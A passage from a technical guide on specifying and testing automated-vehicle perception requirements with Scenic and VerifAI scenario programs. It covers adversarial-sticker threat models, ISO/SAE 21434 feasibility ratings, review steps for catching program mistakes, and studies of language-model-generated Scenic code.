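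$$\Pr_{e \sim E}\,[\,S \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ in } (e, a) \text{ for every } a \in A\,]$$

The detector's success rate when the attacker chooses an attack for each scene can never be higher than its rate against one fixed attack, because a detector that withstands every attack in a scene also withstands the fixed one. It can be much lower. If there are 200 possible sticker positions and each defeats the detector in a different 0.5% of scenes, the detector succeeds in 99.5% of scenes against any fixed position, but in none when the attacker can choose the position for each scene.

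Many attackers fall somewhere between these cases. A sticker stays where it is, but someone who has taken over a digital billboard can change the picture with the weather. If $o(e)$ is what the attacker can observe, the choice is a strategy $\pi$ that assigns an attack to each observation, and the requirement takes the minimum over strategies:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \Pr_{e \sim E}\,[\,S \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ in } (e, \pi(o(e)))\,] \ge p$$

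An attacker who sees only whether it is raining can use A in rain and B otherwise, which is already enough to bring the detector down to 50%.

An attacker may also choose the time. Someone who attaches the sticker at position A only on rainy days succeeds in every scene, so the 30% share of rain becomes irrelevant. The separate limits for rain and dry weather, which the previous section recommended for other reasons, also protect against this. If the perception system's minimum success rate over attacks meets the limit for each kind of weather, an attacker who waits for one kind can't push the rate below the lower of the two limits.

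### The adversary as the environment

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, fit attacks into the scheme of system, environment and specification. The network is S, the adversary is E, and robustness is φ. Given an input $x$, the adversary looks for another input $x^*$ that meets three constraints:

1. Admissibility: $x^*$ belongs to the set of allowed inputs.
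2. Distance: a measure $\mu(x, x^*)$ of the difference between the two inputs stays within a bound set by $\alpha$.
3. Target behaviour: replacing $x$ with $x^*$ changes the network's behaviour by at least $\beta$.

If such an $x^*$ exists, the network has failed for $x$. In the sticker example, $x$ is the image of the unaltered car and the allowed inputs are images of the same scene with one sticker on the car. The distance could be the area of the sticker, with $\alpha$ set to 900 cm². The target behaviour is that the detector finds the car in $x$ and misses it in $x^*$.

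The definition is useful because it separates disputes that people tend to mix up. Whether anyone could carry out the attack is a question about the first two constraints, and whether the result matters is a question about the third. Dreossi and colleagues express more than a dozen published techniques in this form, including one example of each order of choice. In the first, from work on training robust networks, the adversary maximizes the loss $L$, a measure of the network's error, separately for every image:

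$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker sees the image first. In the other example, the attacker makes a single object $x'$ that should fool the network under a whole distribution of transformations $t$, such as rotations:

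$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big]$$

where $y_t$ is the wrong answer that the attacker wants. A printed sticker follows this second order.

The basic definition is local, meaning it applies to one input at a time. A laboratory might draw 1,000 scenes, look for a successful attack on each and report the share of scenes without one. With placements A and B, it would report about 50%, although no sticker kept in a fixed position brings that share below 70%. This method errs on the safe side, but a detector may fail the test because of attacks that require moving the sticker between scenes.

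Most of the scheme carries over from pixels to scenes. Dreossi and colleagues include attacks in which a renderer turns an abstract description of the world into an image, so the adversary searches over scenes. In their account, the adversary succeeds only if the scene makes the whole system violate its specification. A scenario program can define which scenes the adversary is allowed to use in such a search.

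The distance constraint works poorly for scenes. A small change in pixel values reasonably guarantees that the correct answer has stayed the same. Scenes have no obvious single measure of distance, since nobody can say whether moving a sticker by 20 cm is a larger change than turning it by 30°. Closeness to an original scene is also irrelevant if the attacker can park a trailer at the roadside. Separate limits on each variable work better. In the scene-level case, Dreossi and colleagues instead use the distance to make the adversary find a varied set of failures. Their formula keeps the failures at most $\alpha$ apart, although variety would require them to be at least $\alpha$ apart.

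They describe the attacker's knowledge only briefly. A white-box attacker has access to the network's architecture and perhaps its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The three constraints don't include this distinction or the cost of an attack, and they account for how often conditions occur naturally only if the user writes an expectation into one of them.

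### External parameters in Scenic and VerifAI

In Scenic, an author can mark the attacker's variables as external parameters, whose values come from a search tool. The built-in connection is to VerifAI. For the sticker, the program might contain these lines:

```
param verifaiSamplerType = 'ce'
param stickerX = VerifaiRange(-0.6, 0.6)
param stickerY = VerifaiRange(0.4, 1.0)
param pattern = VerifaiOptions(['p1.png', 'p2.png', 'p3.png'])
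```

The first line selects the search method, here cross-entropy. The next two give the sticker's position on the back of the car in metres, and the last lists three printed patterns to choose from. These are global parameters, so the simulator interface has to place the sticker.

Scenic obtains the values of all external parameters before it draws any other random value, according to its documentation. The attacker therefore chooses before the natural conditions are drawn, as in the mixed form. To model an attacker who can see the weather, the author can declare one set of parameters for rain and another for dry weather, then use the set that matches the weather drawn. ASAM OpenSCENARIO similarly lets external applications set a scenario's parameters, as ASAM's *Parameters* explains.

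VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists five samplers:

| Sampler | Learns from earlier simulations | How it picks the next value |
|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Independently of earlier values |
| Halton | No | From a fixed sequence that fills the range evenly |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | From a distribution that shifts towards values with low scores |
| Bayesian optimization | Yes | Where a statistical model of the scores so far suggests a low score |
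| Simulated annealing | Yes | Near the current value, occasionally accepting a worse one |

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) still listed simulated annealing among the methods that use no feedback, so a requirement that names simulated annealing should also give VerifAI's version number. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) describes a further sampler that handles several measures of performance at once and favours scenarios in which the system does badly on more than one of them.

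The default sampler is Halton, so if an author writes `VerifaiRange` and leaves out the first line of the example, Scenic sweeps the positions evenly without searching for the worst one. To use the cross-entropy sampler, the test script must also pass Scenic a score for the previous scene.

That score is a problem for the mixed form because it describes one scene, while the formula uses the rate at which an attack causes failures over all natural conditions. A sticker that works only in rain gets a bad score whenever the weather is dry, and the sampler may move away from it. The test script can avoid this by holding each candidate attack fixed, drawing perhaps 50 scenes, and using the share of misses to guide the search. The script then has to run the search itself instead of leaving it to Scenic.

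Constraints can also let the attacker change how often it rains in the test scenes. Suppose the attacker drives the car ahead and chooses the gap, and the program still contains `require weather == 'dry' or gap < 30`. If the attacker chooses 50 m, Scenic discards every rainy scene, and the share of rain falls from 30% to zero, while at 20 m it stays at 30%. The program's author should therefore avoid constraints that link the attacker's variables to natural ones, except where the combination is physically impossible.

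The VerifAI paper gives an example of what such a search can find. A simulated ego vehicle had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. The search could vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the ego vehicle's speed and reaction time. Dreossi and colleagues report that the neural network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the ego vehicle changed lanes too late and crashed. The experiment had no attacker, but someone could have exploited this failure by placing an orange car behind the cones.

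A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. If the detector passes at 598 randomly chosen sticker positions, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it fails at no more than 0.5% of all positions. The detector at the start of this section fails at exactly 0.5% of positions, and an attacker defeats it every time. Samplers that use earlier results to choose the next position don't support even the 0.5% bound, because their draws are not independent and may concentrate on a harmless region.

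The share of failures in a search is not a failure rate, because it depends on the sampler. *Scenic and VerifAI* (Seshia, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a search with 1,294 simulations of an automated car turning right while a pedestrian crosses. The car violated the safety property in 2% of them, but another sampler could have produced a different percentage for the same car.

If $A$ is a short list, the laboratory can bound the minimum by testing each attack on its own sample of scenes and applying the confidence bounds from the previous section to each. If the list is too long, a search can select a few candidates, but the laboratory must measure them on fresh scenes. Suppose all 200 placements have a true miss rate of 10% and the search tries each on 20 scenes. In about 90% of such searches, the worst placement will show at least 6 misses, or 30%, by chance. Measuring the selected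 candidates on fresh scenes still gives no bound for the attacks that the search did not select.

### What a threat assumption must fix

The table lists what the author has to decide, with invented limits for the sticker.

| Item | Limit in the example | Can a scenario program express it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can alter | One printed sheet on the car ahead, nothing on the ego vehicle | Yes, as an object or a parameter |
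| Size and placement | 30 by 30 cm, flat, clear of the lights and number plate | Yes, with ranges and constraints |
| Movement | The car with the sticker drives normally | Yes, with a behaviour |
| Pattern on the sheet | Any printable colours | Only as a choice among finished images |
| Knowledge of the detector | Its outputs, but not its parameters | No |
| Number of attempts | 10,000 trials in preparation, one sticker on the road | No, only the test script can |
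| Timing | The attacker attaches the sheet before knowing the conditions and leaves it there | In part, through the order of choice |
| Cost | Ordinary printing equipment | No |

Researchers usually state some of these limits. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the attacker may place printed patterns only on existing advertising surfaces, such as billboards and bus shelter panels. The attacker doesn't know which model the target vehicle uses and can't alter its sensors or software. A scenario program could list every such surface on the map, but it couldn't specify what the attacker knows about the model.

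The same division appears in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026), which concerns vehicles that share what their sensors detect. The attacker builds a solid object that produces misleading laser reflections and mounts it on a vehicle or leaves it at a plausible place beside the road. A scenario program can easily specify the object's shape, position and orientation. But the attacker also needs white-box knowledge of the perception model to prepare the attack, and a program cannot control whether the attacker has it.

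An attacker's knowledge is hard to express because it affects which stickers the attacker can find, not which ones are physically possible. The minimum in the mixed form assumes an attacker who finds the best sticker. A requirement meant to cover only less capable attackers must specify how the test team generates attacks, for instance with access to the detector's outputs and a limited number of trials.

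The number of attempts has to cover both preparation and use. An attacker who buys the car can run unlimited trials on it, so the minimum is a realistic model. On the road, repeated tries raise the attacker's overall chance of success even if each one rarely works. An attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

The pattern on the sheet is the part of the attack that a scenario program is least able to describe. Fremont and colleagues describe Scenic as concerned mainly with geometry, leaving rendering details to the simulator. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, for example, they could control a car's overall colour but not the shape of its model. An image of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 colour values, far too many for VerifAI's samplers to search in practice. Attackers normally compute such patterns using the network itself or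 a substitute for it. The program can only choose among the resulting files, which the simulator must then render faithfully.

A test that uses ready-made patterns is only as strong as the method that produced them. In their survey of attacks, Dreossi and colleagues mention a method designed for networks on which the usual gradient-based attacks perform poorly, so a detector can resist one method and fail against another. The requirement should name the method, and the test team should apply it to the delivered detector, because patterns made for an earlier version may no longer work.

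### Attack feasibility in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 is the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Under it, analysts rate the impact of each threat and the feasibility of each attack path (from very low to high), then combine the two into a risk value. The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three example methods. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the points for the most detailed method, which adds up five factors. The ratings for the sticker below are invented.

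| Factor | Range of points | First attacker | Someone who copies the sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 17 (up to six months) | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (multiple experts) | 6 (expert) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 (easy) | 1 |
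| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (multiple bespoke) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 24 | 1 |

A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The attack therefore has low feasibility for its inventor and high feasibility for anyone who later downloads the file. The rating depends heavily on the time estimate. If the inventor needs one month instead of six, the sum falls from 24 to 11 and the rating changes from low to high.

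Breier and Hou studied attacks on a vehicle's electronics rather than its perception, and found the same instability. One of their example attacks uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb the check of a software update. It can receive any of the four ratings, depending on who attacks and whether the method is already known. Under the two other methods in the annex, every attack that needs physical access gets a very low rating, whatever the design of the component. It is not obvious whether a sticker on another car counts as physical access, since the attacker never touches the vehicle under test, but an analyst who decides that it does must rate the attack very low.

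Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the effort needed to attack machine learning in autonomous vehicles and concluded that no single value can represent it, so they use four that analysts must interpret separately. A single scale is still convenient for ranking many attacks. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras and their image processing, follows ISO/SAE 21434 in rating impact and feasibility from one to four and combining them into a risk value from one to five.

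The author of a requirement should use feasibility ratings to decide which attacks belong in $A$, and could, for example, include every attack rated medium or high. The ratings should not appear in the formula for the requirement, because they are not probabilities. For hardware, Breier and Hou recommend rating an attack by how feasible it is for someone repeating a known method, unless there is evidence that the preparatory work has to be redone for each unit. They point out that vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives others plenty of time to repeat an attack. The argument seems at least as strong for stickers, which anyone can print.

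The standard also covers attacks that the author leaves out. If a manufacturer retains a risk based on assumptions, it records the reasons as a cybersecurity claim, which may be subject to monitoring. For example, a manufacturer might claim that nobody can make a working sticker without the network's parameters. That claim would need review as soon as someone published a working sticker made without them.

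### Whether the limits can be justified

Limiting what an attacker may know seems justified at first. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models whose software they did not know. The attacks were meant to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute network and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

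But 6.67% is exactly 2 out of 30, so the remaining two combinations must have worked every time. The attack's failure on other models does not protect someone who owns the affected car. The overall rate averages over attacks and vehicles, so it has the same defect as the 0.5% in the sticker example. An attacker who can buy or rent the right car will find out which combination works without seeing the network's parameters.

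Wang and colleagues also found a reason why many attacks fail. The commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign only 35% of the time. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50 to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the network.

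A manufacturer can claim credit for such a memory only if the requirement covers the whole approach to the sign rather than single images. The results for signs may not apply to a car ahead, because the car moves.

Limits on timing have better support. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) assume that the attacker attaches a printed pattern once and can't adapt it later, and they measure where it works as the viewpoint and distance change. In reconstructions of real scenes, patterns that worked from the view they were made for often failed outside a narrow range of other views. A demonstration from one camera position can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

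Yuan and Zhang report the set of conditions in which an attack succeeds, which they call its operational envelope. A scenario program can add how likely each condition is. If a pattern works only at distances from 10 to 25 m, it succeeds in 17% of scenes under `Range(10, 100)`, which draws distances uniformly from 10 to 100 m. But in slow traffic, a car may spend most of its time within the pattern's working range. That range can also be widened, since patterns designed for changing viewpoints worked in a larger part of the scene.

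On this evidence, a requirement can justifiably limit the size of the attacker's patch, how it is attached and the order in which choices are made, because these limits follow from the physical nature of a printed sheet. Limits on what the attacker knows about the detector are much harder to defend for a car that anyone can buy. It is safer to give the test team full access to the detector and restrict the attacker through geometry.

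### A clause for the sticker

The following paragraphs could extend the clause in the previous section. The figures are again examples.

> 7. The attacker may fix one flat printed sheet of up to 30 by 30 cm to the back of the car ahead, in any of the 200 positions in `positions.csv`. The attacker chooses the position and pattern before knowing the weather, light or distance, and cannot change them or alter anything else.
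> 8. After the supplier has delivered the detector, the approver's test team produces one pattern for each position. The team has full access to the detector, follows the method and trial limit in `attack.md`, and does not use scenes from the final test.
> 9. For each position, the laboratory tests the detector on 200 dry and 200 rainy scenes. In each kind of weather, the detector shall find the car with probability at least 90%, shown at 95% confidence, which allows up to 12 misses.

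The test takes 80,000 images. The laboratory can use the same 400 natural scenes for all positions, because a detector that exceeds the limit at one position still has to pass the test for that position. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% at every position and in both kinds of weather passes all 400 tests at least 90% of the time. The detector from the start of this section fails because it misses every car at its bad position.

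The 90% applies only to the 200 patterns that the test team made. Someone else may compute a more effective pattern, and the methods for computing them will probably improve during the life of the car. The approver should therefore set a date for revising `attack.md` and repeating the test, even if the detector has not changed.

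## Checking that the program says what its authors meant

The clauses for the detector and the sticker both refer to a scenario program, so a mistake in the program becomes part of the requirement. A program that runs without an error message may still contain such a mistake. To find it, a reviewer needs a record of what the authors intended, such as the table of decisions for the running example. Only road data can show whether those decisions match real roads.

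### A review in five steps

The review below starts with reading the program and ends with testing it. Most steps include a mistake planted in the running example to show what the step can find.

The reviewer starts by listing every variable that can affect the image, including those that don't appear in the program. For example, Scenic's world model for CARLA sets default values for several global parameters. Functions can also have defaults. In Scenic's CARLA library, the action that changes a traffic light has an effect only if the car is within a set distance of the light, which is 100 m unless the author changes it.

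Suppose the author has typed `param sunHieght = Range(0, 60)`. Part of the list might then look like this (the defaults are invented):

| Variable | Range and weights | Set in | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weather` | Dry 0.7, rain 0.3 | Program | Varied |
| `sunHieght` | 0–60°, uniform | Program | None |
| `sunHeight` | 45° in every scene | Simulator interface | Varied, 0–60° |
| `gap` | 10–100 m, uniform | Program | Varied, 10–100 m |
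| Direction of the car ahead | −5 to 5 from the traffic direction, plus noise | Program | None |
| Model of the car ahead | 13 models, equally likely | World model | Varied |

The misspelt parameter has no decision beside it, and the correctly spelt one never varies. The test would contain no low sun.

Published descriptions often leave out defaults. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues wrote that their general test programs specified only that the cars face within 10° of the road direction. The journal version adds that the time of day was sampled uniformly over 24 hours, so a large share of the images showed roads at night.

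A list of variables can't show how they interact, and a value that looks right may have the wrong unit. The next step is therefore to draw about 3,000 scenes, plot a hundred of them from above and make a histogram of each variable. The plots would immediately show, for example, if the author had left `deg` out of `facing Range(-5, 5) deg`. The row in the table would still look plausible, but Scenic measures angles in radians, and 5 radians is 286°, so fewer than 2% of the cars ahead would face within 5° of the traffic direction before rejection.

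With 3,000 scenes, the measured share of rainy scenes will normally be within two percentage points of the true share. A kind of scene that occurs once in 1,000 draws has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Rarer mistakes will often go unnoticed, as will mistakes in any property that nobody plots.

The reviewer then compares the frequencies before and after rejection, since a constraint on one variable can shift the others. For the first set of figures, the reviewer removes the `require` statements and relaxes the built-in rules, for example with the property `allowCollisions`. Suppose the author has added `require ego can see lead`, so that the detector doesn't have to find hidden cars, but has left the ego vehicle's view distance at 30 m, as in the *Grand Theft Auto V* library. On straight roads, with all other constraints ignored, the comparison gives:

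| Share of scenes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30% | 30% |
| Car ahead within 30 m | 22% | 90% |
| Car ahead beyond 55 m | 50% | 0% |

The histogram of distances would already have looked odd. Removing one constraint at a time shows which line is responsible.

A published example seems to contain the same mistake. Fremont and colleagues describe one of their programs as creating an oncoming car 20 to 40 m ahead, and its text contains these numbers. But its ego vehicle can see only 30 m, so under the visibility rule of that time practically no car can be more than about 32 m away. Two other programs in the same collection raise the view distance to 60 m, so the authors knew about the limit and probably overlooked it here.

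This comparison doesn't find weights that were wrong from the start. If the author swapped the weights for dry weather and rain, both columns would show 70% rain.

The rejection rate needs its own check. The reviewer estimates what share of draws each constraint should reject, then counts how many it does reject. Suppose the authors agree to leave out rain with the sun below 10°, and someone adds this line:

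```
require weather != 'Rain' or globalParameters.sunHeight > 10
```

The condition should reject 0.3 × 10/60 = 5% of draws, but it rejects none because the value in the program is `'rain'` with a lowercase r, which makes the condition always true. The previous step would have shown no change in any frequency, which looks like a good result.

Counting rejections by road also helps. If a map has 200 equally likely roads and a constraint rejects every scene on five of them, all sharp bends, the overall rejection rate rises by at most 2.5 percentage points, even though the test no longer covers those five roads.

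A constraint can reject scenes at the expected rate and still reject the wrong ones. If the line above had the correct spelling but `< 50` instead of `> 10`, it would also reject 5% of draws, but those would be the rainy scenes with the highest sun.

### Scenes that must be possible or impossible

For the last step, the reviewer needs an acceptance list, which names kinds of scene that the program must be able to produce and kinds that it must never produce. Someone other than the program's author should write it, using the decisions and without looking at the program. For the running example, it might begin like this:

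| Kind of scene | Must be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead 90–100 m away, in rain | Possible | The requirement includes both |
| Car ahead over 80 m away, on a bend with a radius below 250 m | Possible | The engineer decided to vary bends |
| Dark van in rain, with the sun below 10° | Possible | A detector may be weak here |
| One-way street with two lanes | Impossible | The authors meant one lane in each direction |
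| Car ahead partly on the verge | Impossible | The authors meant cars driving on the road |

The running example already fails the fourth test because its filter accepts such streets, so this step doesn't need a planted mistake. The earlier steps would probably not have revealed the error, since the list of variables contains "two-lane roads", as expected.

To test an entry, the reviewer adds its condition to a copy of the program, for example `require weather == 'rain' and gap > 90`, and runs Scenic to search for a scene. A constraint can only remove scenes, so any scene Scenic finds was possible in the original program. The entry must describe a range of distances, not an exact distance.

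If Scenic finds no matching scene, such a scene may be impossible or merely rare. If one try in 10,000 meets the condition, a search with the default limit of 2,000 tries misses it 82% of the time. A limit of 30,000 reduces that to 5%. The test script should therefore raise the limit for the entries that must be impossible.

The team should run the whole list after every change to the program, map, libraries or version of Scenic, and should add an entry for each mistake found later, since no list can include a scene that nobody has thought of. Agreeing on the entries may take longer than writing the program, as the 30 hours of discussion about FRET's formulas suggest. The list also needs a few frequencies, such as "rain in 28 to 32% of scenes", because a program with swapped weights can still produce every scene it should.

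### The red-light experiment

An experiment from the Scenic paper shows what a reviewer can learn from a program when the prose is unclear. Fremont and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test driving software that plans and steers but has no perception system. The ego vehicle approaches a junction to turn right, its light changes to green, and a crossing car runs the red light. The simulations vary the junction, the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 m/s), and the distance between the two cars at which the light changes. The cars must always stay more than 5 m apart. The software broke this rule in about 21% of 2,000 simulations on one map and about 17% of 2,000 on another.

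According to the 2020 preprint, the distance that triggers the light was drawn uniformly from 10 to 20 m. A few lines later, the preprint places most failures between 15 and 25 m. If both passages refer to the same distance, they contradict each other, because no run could have a trigger above 20 m. The journal version gives the range as 10 to 30 m, which resolves the contradiction. The failure rates are the same in both versions, so the authors probably corrected the text without repeating the experiment.

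The failure rates could not have revealed the slip. Suppose the failures were spread evenly between 15 and 25 m, with none elsewhere. That band covers half of a range from 10 to 20 m and half of a range from 10 to 30 m, so both programs would produce the same failure rate. A histogram of the trigger distances would have shown the difference.

A reviewer with the program could settle the range by reading one line. The journal version refers readers to the paper's appendix for the code, but the collection of programs in the preprint with the wrong range doesn't include this one. The program would also settle several other questions:

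- Did Scenic draw the values, or did VerifAI's search supply them as external parameters? The paper calls them uniformly random but also says that VerifAI generated the scenarios. The 21% is not a failure rate if that search learned from earlier runs.
- Were all four-way junctions equally likely, and did a constraint exclude some of them?
- Where did the cars start, and what minimum distance did the crossing car keep from a car in front?

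The 5 m rule is harder to interpret because VerifAI checked it, and its definition may be in a separate script. If the distance is measured between the cars' centres, two cars side by side in 3.5 m lanes break the rule without being in danger. This could matter because the worst junctions had four-lane roads. Fremont and colleagues observed both cars merging into one lane at such junctions, but they don't say what share of the failures happened this way.

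The code also can't show which range the authors intended, only which one they used. If a requirement repeats ranges in prose, a script should copy them from the program, and the requirement should state that the program takes precedence if the two differ.

### Programs written by language models

Writing Scenic takes practice, so an engineer may prefer to describe a scene in English and let a large language model write the program. In 2024, a system called ScenicNL used this approach to generate programs from Californian reports of collisions involving automated vehicles. Its developers reported that 90% of the programs had correct syntax. A program with correct syntax may still fail to produce a scene, or may produce one that doesn't match the report.

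Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, compared 13 models and 14 ways of prompting them. They collected 146 pairs of descriptions and programs and set aside 30 for testing, ten each of low, medium and high difficulty. They counted how many of the generated programs compiled and how many could produce a simulation in CARLA. Eleven researchers also rated the results from five of the models.

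When the prompt contained only the task, none of the 30 programs from OpenAI's GPT-4o compiled. With reasoning steps, documentation and three similar examples in the prompt, 87% compiled and 70% could produce a simulation. The raters gave GPT-4o 52.8 points out of 100, the highest score of the five models. They gave the reference programs 93.8. Descriptions without a simulation apparently counted as zero, which would mean that GPT-4o's 20 rated simulations averaged about 79 points. Together, the five models scored 67% of the maximum on easy descriptions and 24% on hard ones.

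The share of programs that run is a weak indicator of quality. Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83% on this measure and beat GPT-4o, but its scenes often lacked key elements of the description or contained unintended ones. Across the five models, the rank correlation between this share and the raters' scores was only 0.3, though five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

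The system in *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits a scenario description into the road layout, the ego vehicle's behaviour, the other objects and any restrictions. The user can correct this outline in a chat before the model writes the code for each part in turn. Gao and colleagues tested the system on 123 descriptions from a CARLA competition, the US road safety agency and United Nations regulations. For each program that ran, a human evaluator scored how well the road, traffic lights, moving objects, weather and other features matched the description.

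The table compares the system with two earlier methods. ChatScene assembles programs from stored pieces of code, and NL2Scenic is the method of Bauerfeind and colleagues. All three methods used Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Method | Programs that run | Average match of those that run | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76.4% | 76.1% | 58.2% |
| ChatScene | 30.1% | 36.7% | 11.0% |
| NL2Scenic | 16.3% | 66.8% | 10.9% |

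NL2Scenic produced about half as many working programs as ChatScene, but its programs matched the descriptions much better. For a requirement, producing fewer working programs is the safer weakness, since everyone notices when a program doesn't run.

The scores in the last column include partial credit, for example for a program with the right road and the wrong traffic. The share of programs that match in every respect therefore can't be higher than 58.2% and is probably lower. Chat2Scenic was best at weather and time of day, with an average match of 96%, and worst at moving objects, with 58%.

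Neither study checked whether the probabilities were right. A video shows only one run, and a car 40 m away fits both `Range(10, 100)` and `Range(10, 50)`. Chat2Scenic may also fill gaps in the description without asking the user. If it can't detect the map, weather or car model with enough confidence, it defaults to the Town05 map, clear noon or a Lincoln MKZ. An engineer who forgot to mention the weather would get clear noon in every scene, though the list of variables in the first review step would show this.

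Bauerfeind and colleagues found that ChatScene's published programs often didn't match their descriptions, and corrected the pairs by changing either the description or the program. Either correction works for a collection of examples, but in a requirement, changing the description to fit a mistaken program would make the mistake part of what the system must satisfy.

Newer models than these probably make fewer mistakes. But an approver has to judge one particular program, and can't tell from a lower average error rate whether that program is correct.

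### When the model also writes the explanation

A model can add an explanation in plain English, and a busy approver may review only that. Suppose the program contains the earlier constraint on rain and distance, and the explanation reads: "It rains in 30% of scenes. In rain, the car ahead is always within 30 m." Both sentences seem to agree with the program, but it rains in only 8.7% of scenes.

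If an explanation matches the request, the approver learns only that the model can restate the request. The model could have written the same explanation for a different program. A misunderstanding can also affect both the program and its explanation, so that they agree but are both wrong.

A better test is to ask another model, or the same one in a new session, to explain the program without seeing the request. If the explanation differs from the request, the program may contain a mistake. Agreement is limited evidence, because both models may have learned the same wrong rule. As Bauerfeind and colleagues note, public examples of Scenic are scarce and often use outdated syntax, so a model could easily apply version 2 rules to a version 3 program.

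The approver can also have the model state every share and range in its explanation as a number, then check each number against a few thousand draws from Scenic, which don't depend on the model's interpretation of the language. A person should write the acceptance list, or at least approve it before seeing the program, because if the model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same mistake.

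### Whether people read the programs correctly

One argument for scenario programs is that an approver can read them. Vin and colleagues call Scenic readable, and Gao and colleagues describe such languages in general as human-readable, but neither group tested this on readers in their paper. Fremont and colleagues' experiments measured the performance of a detector and of driving software rather than readability. In the study by Bauerfeind and colleagues, 11 raters, five of whom had used Scenic before, saw the code next to a video of the simulation, so their ratings don't show whether they could have understood the code without the video.

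In the example with the oncoming car, the people who designed the language described their own program from the numbers in its text and overlooked a default in the library. An assessor who reads a few such programs a year is likely to make similar mistakes.

An approver can test this directly. Each assessor receives the program and its libraries, without being allowed to run anything, and answers questions such as these about the running example:

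1. In what share of scenes does it rain?
2. Can the car ahead be in the oncoming lane?
3. Before Scenic discards any scenes, is a road 50 m long as likely as one of 5 km?

The correct answers are 30%, no and yes. If ten assessors all answer a question correctly, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar assessors who would get it wrong is still 26%. A wrong answer is more informative, because it shows which line needs a comment or a simpler form.

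## Checking that the program covers the conditions that matter

A program can correctly implement its authors' decisions and still describe traffic that differs from that on the roads where the car is meant to drive. To find such differences, the approver needs outside evidence, such as recorded drives, collision reports and, once the car is on sale, data from cars in use.

### Four faults

A program can lack a variable, give a variable too narrow a range, give a condition the wrong weight, or treat two variables as independent when they are not. The table gives an example of each fault in the running program, with invented figures for the road.

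| Fault | Example | Check that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing variable | The car ahead never has its hazard lights on | Go through crash types and collision reports; examine failures on real images |
| Range too narrow | The car ahead faces within about 5° of the traffic direction, but a car turning into a driveway does not | Look for recorded scenes outside the program's support |
| Wrong weight | Rain in 30% of scenes, but in 12% on the road | Compare the frequency of each variable with road data |
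| Wrong dependence | Distance and rain are independent, but real drivers keep further back in rain | Compare the frequencies of combinations |

Weights are the easiest to check, but the reviewer has to weight the hours in a weather record by traffic because the requirement is defined over scenes. An hour of rain in the evening rush hour affects far more scenes than an hour early on a Sunday.

Errors in how the program's variables depend on each other are harder to notice. Suppose 900 of 3,000 recorded scenes are rainy and 1,500 have a car more than 55 m ahead. Both shares match the running example program if its constraints are ignored. If rain and distance were independent, about 450 scenes would have both, give or take 25 by chance. If the recordings contain 600, the program underrepresents distant cars in rain, which are probably the hardest scenes for the detector. No histogram of a single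 variable would show this. Ten variables give 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the reviewer has to choose the combinations where the detector is most likely to be weak.

To find a range that is too narrow, the reviewer has to determine for each recorded scene whether the program could have produced it.

### Matching recorded scenes to a program

Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether failures found in simulation also happen with real images. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, they present an algorithm that finds real images that fit a given Scenic program. It uses only the images' labels, which list the class, position and heading of the objects in each scene.

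A label matches a program if the program's support contains a suitable scene. One must be able to pair every object in that scene with a different object in the label so that all properties described by both have the same values. The algorithm searches for such a scene as follows:

1. The Scenic compiler turns the program into expression trees, one for each property. A tree shows how the property depends on random draws and on other properties.
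2. The algorithm sorts the properties so that each one comes after those it depends on.
3. It pairs the program's objects with objects in the label.
4. For each property in turn, it writes a formula that combines the program's rule with the recorded value. It passes the formula to an SMT solver, software that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.
5. If the solver finds a solution, the algorithm replaces the property's tree with the recorded value and continues. If there is none, it drops the pairing, along with all others that share the part that failed.
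6. When every property has passed, it checks the `require` statements against the recorded values.

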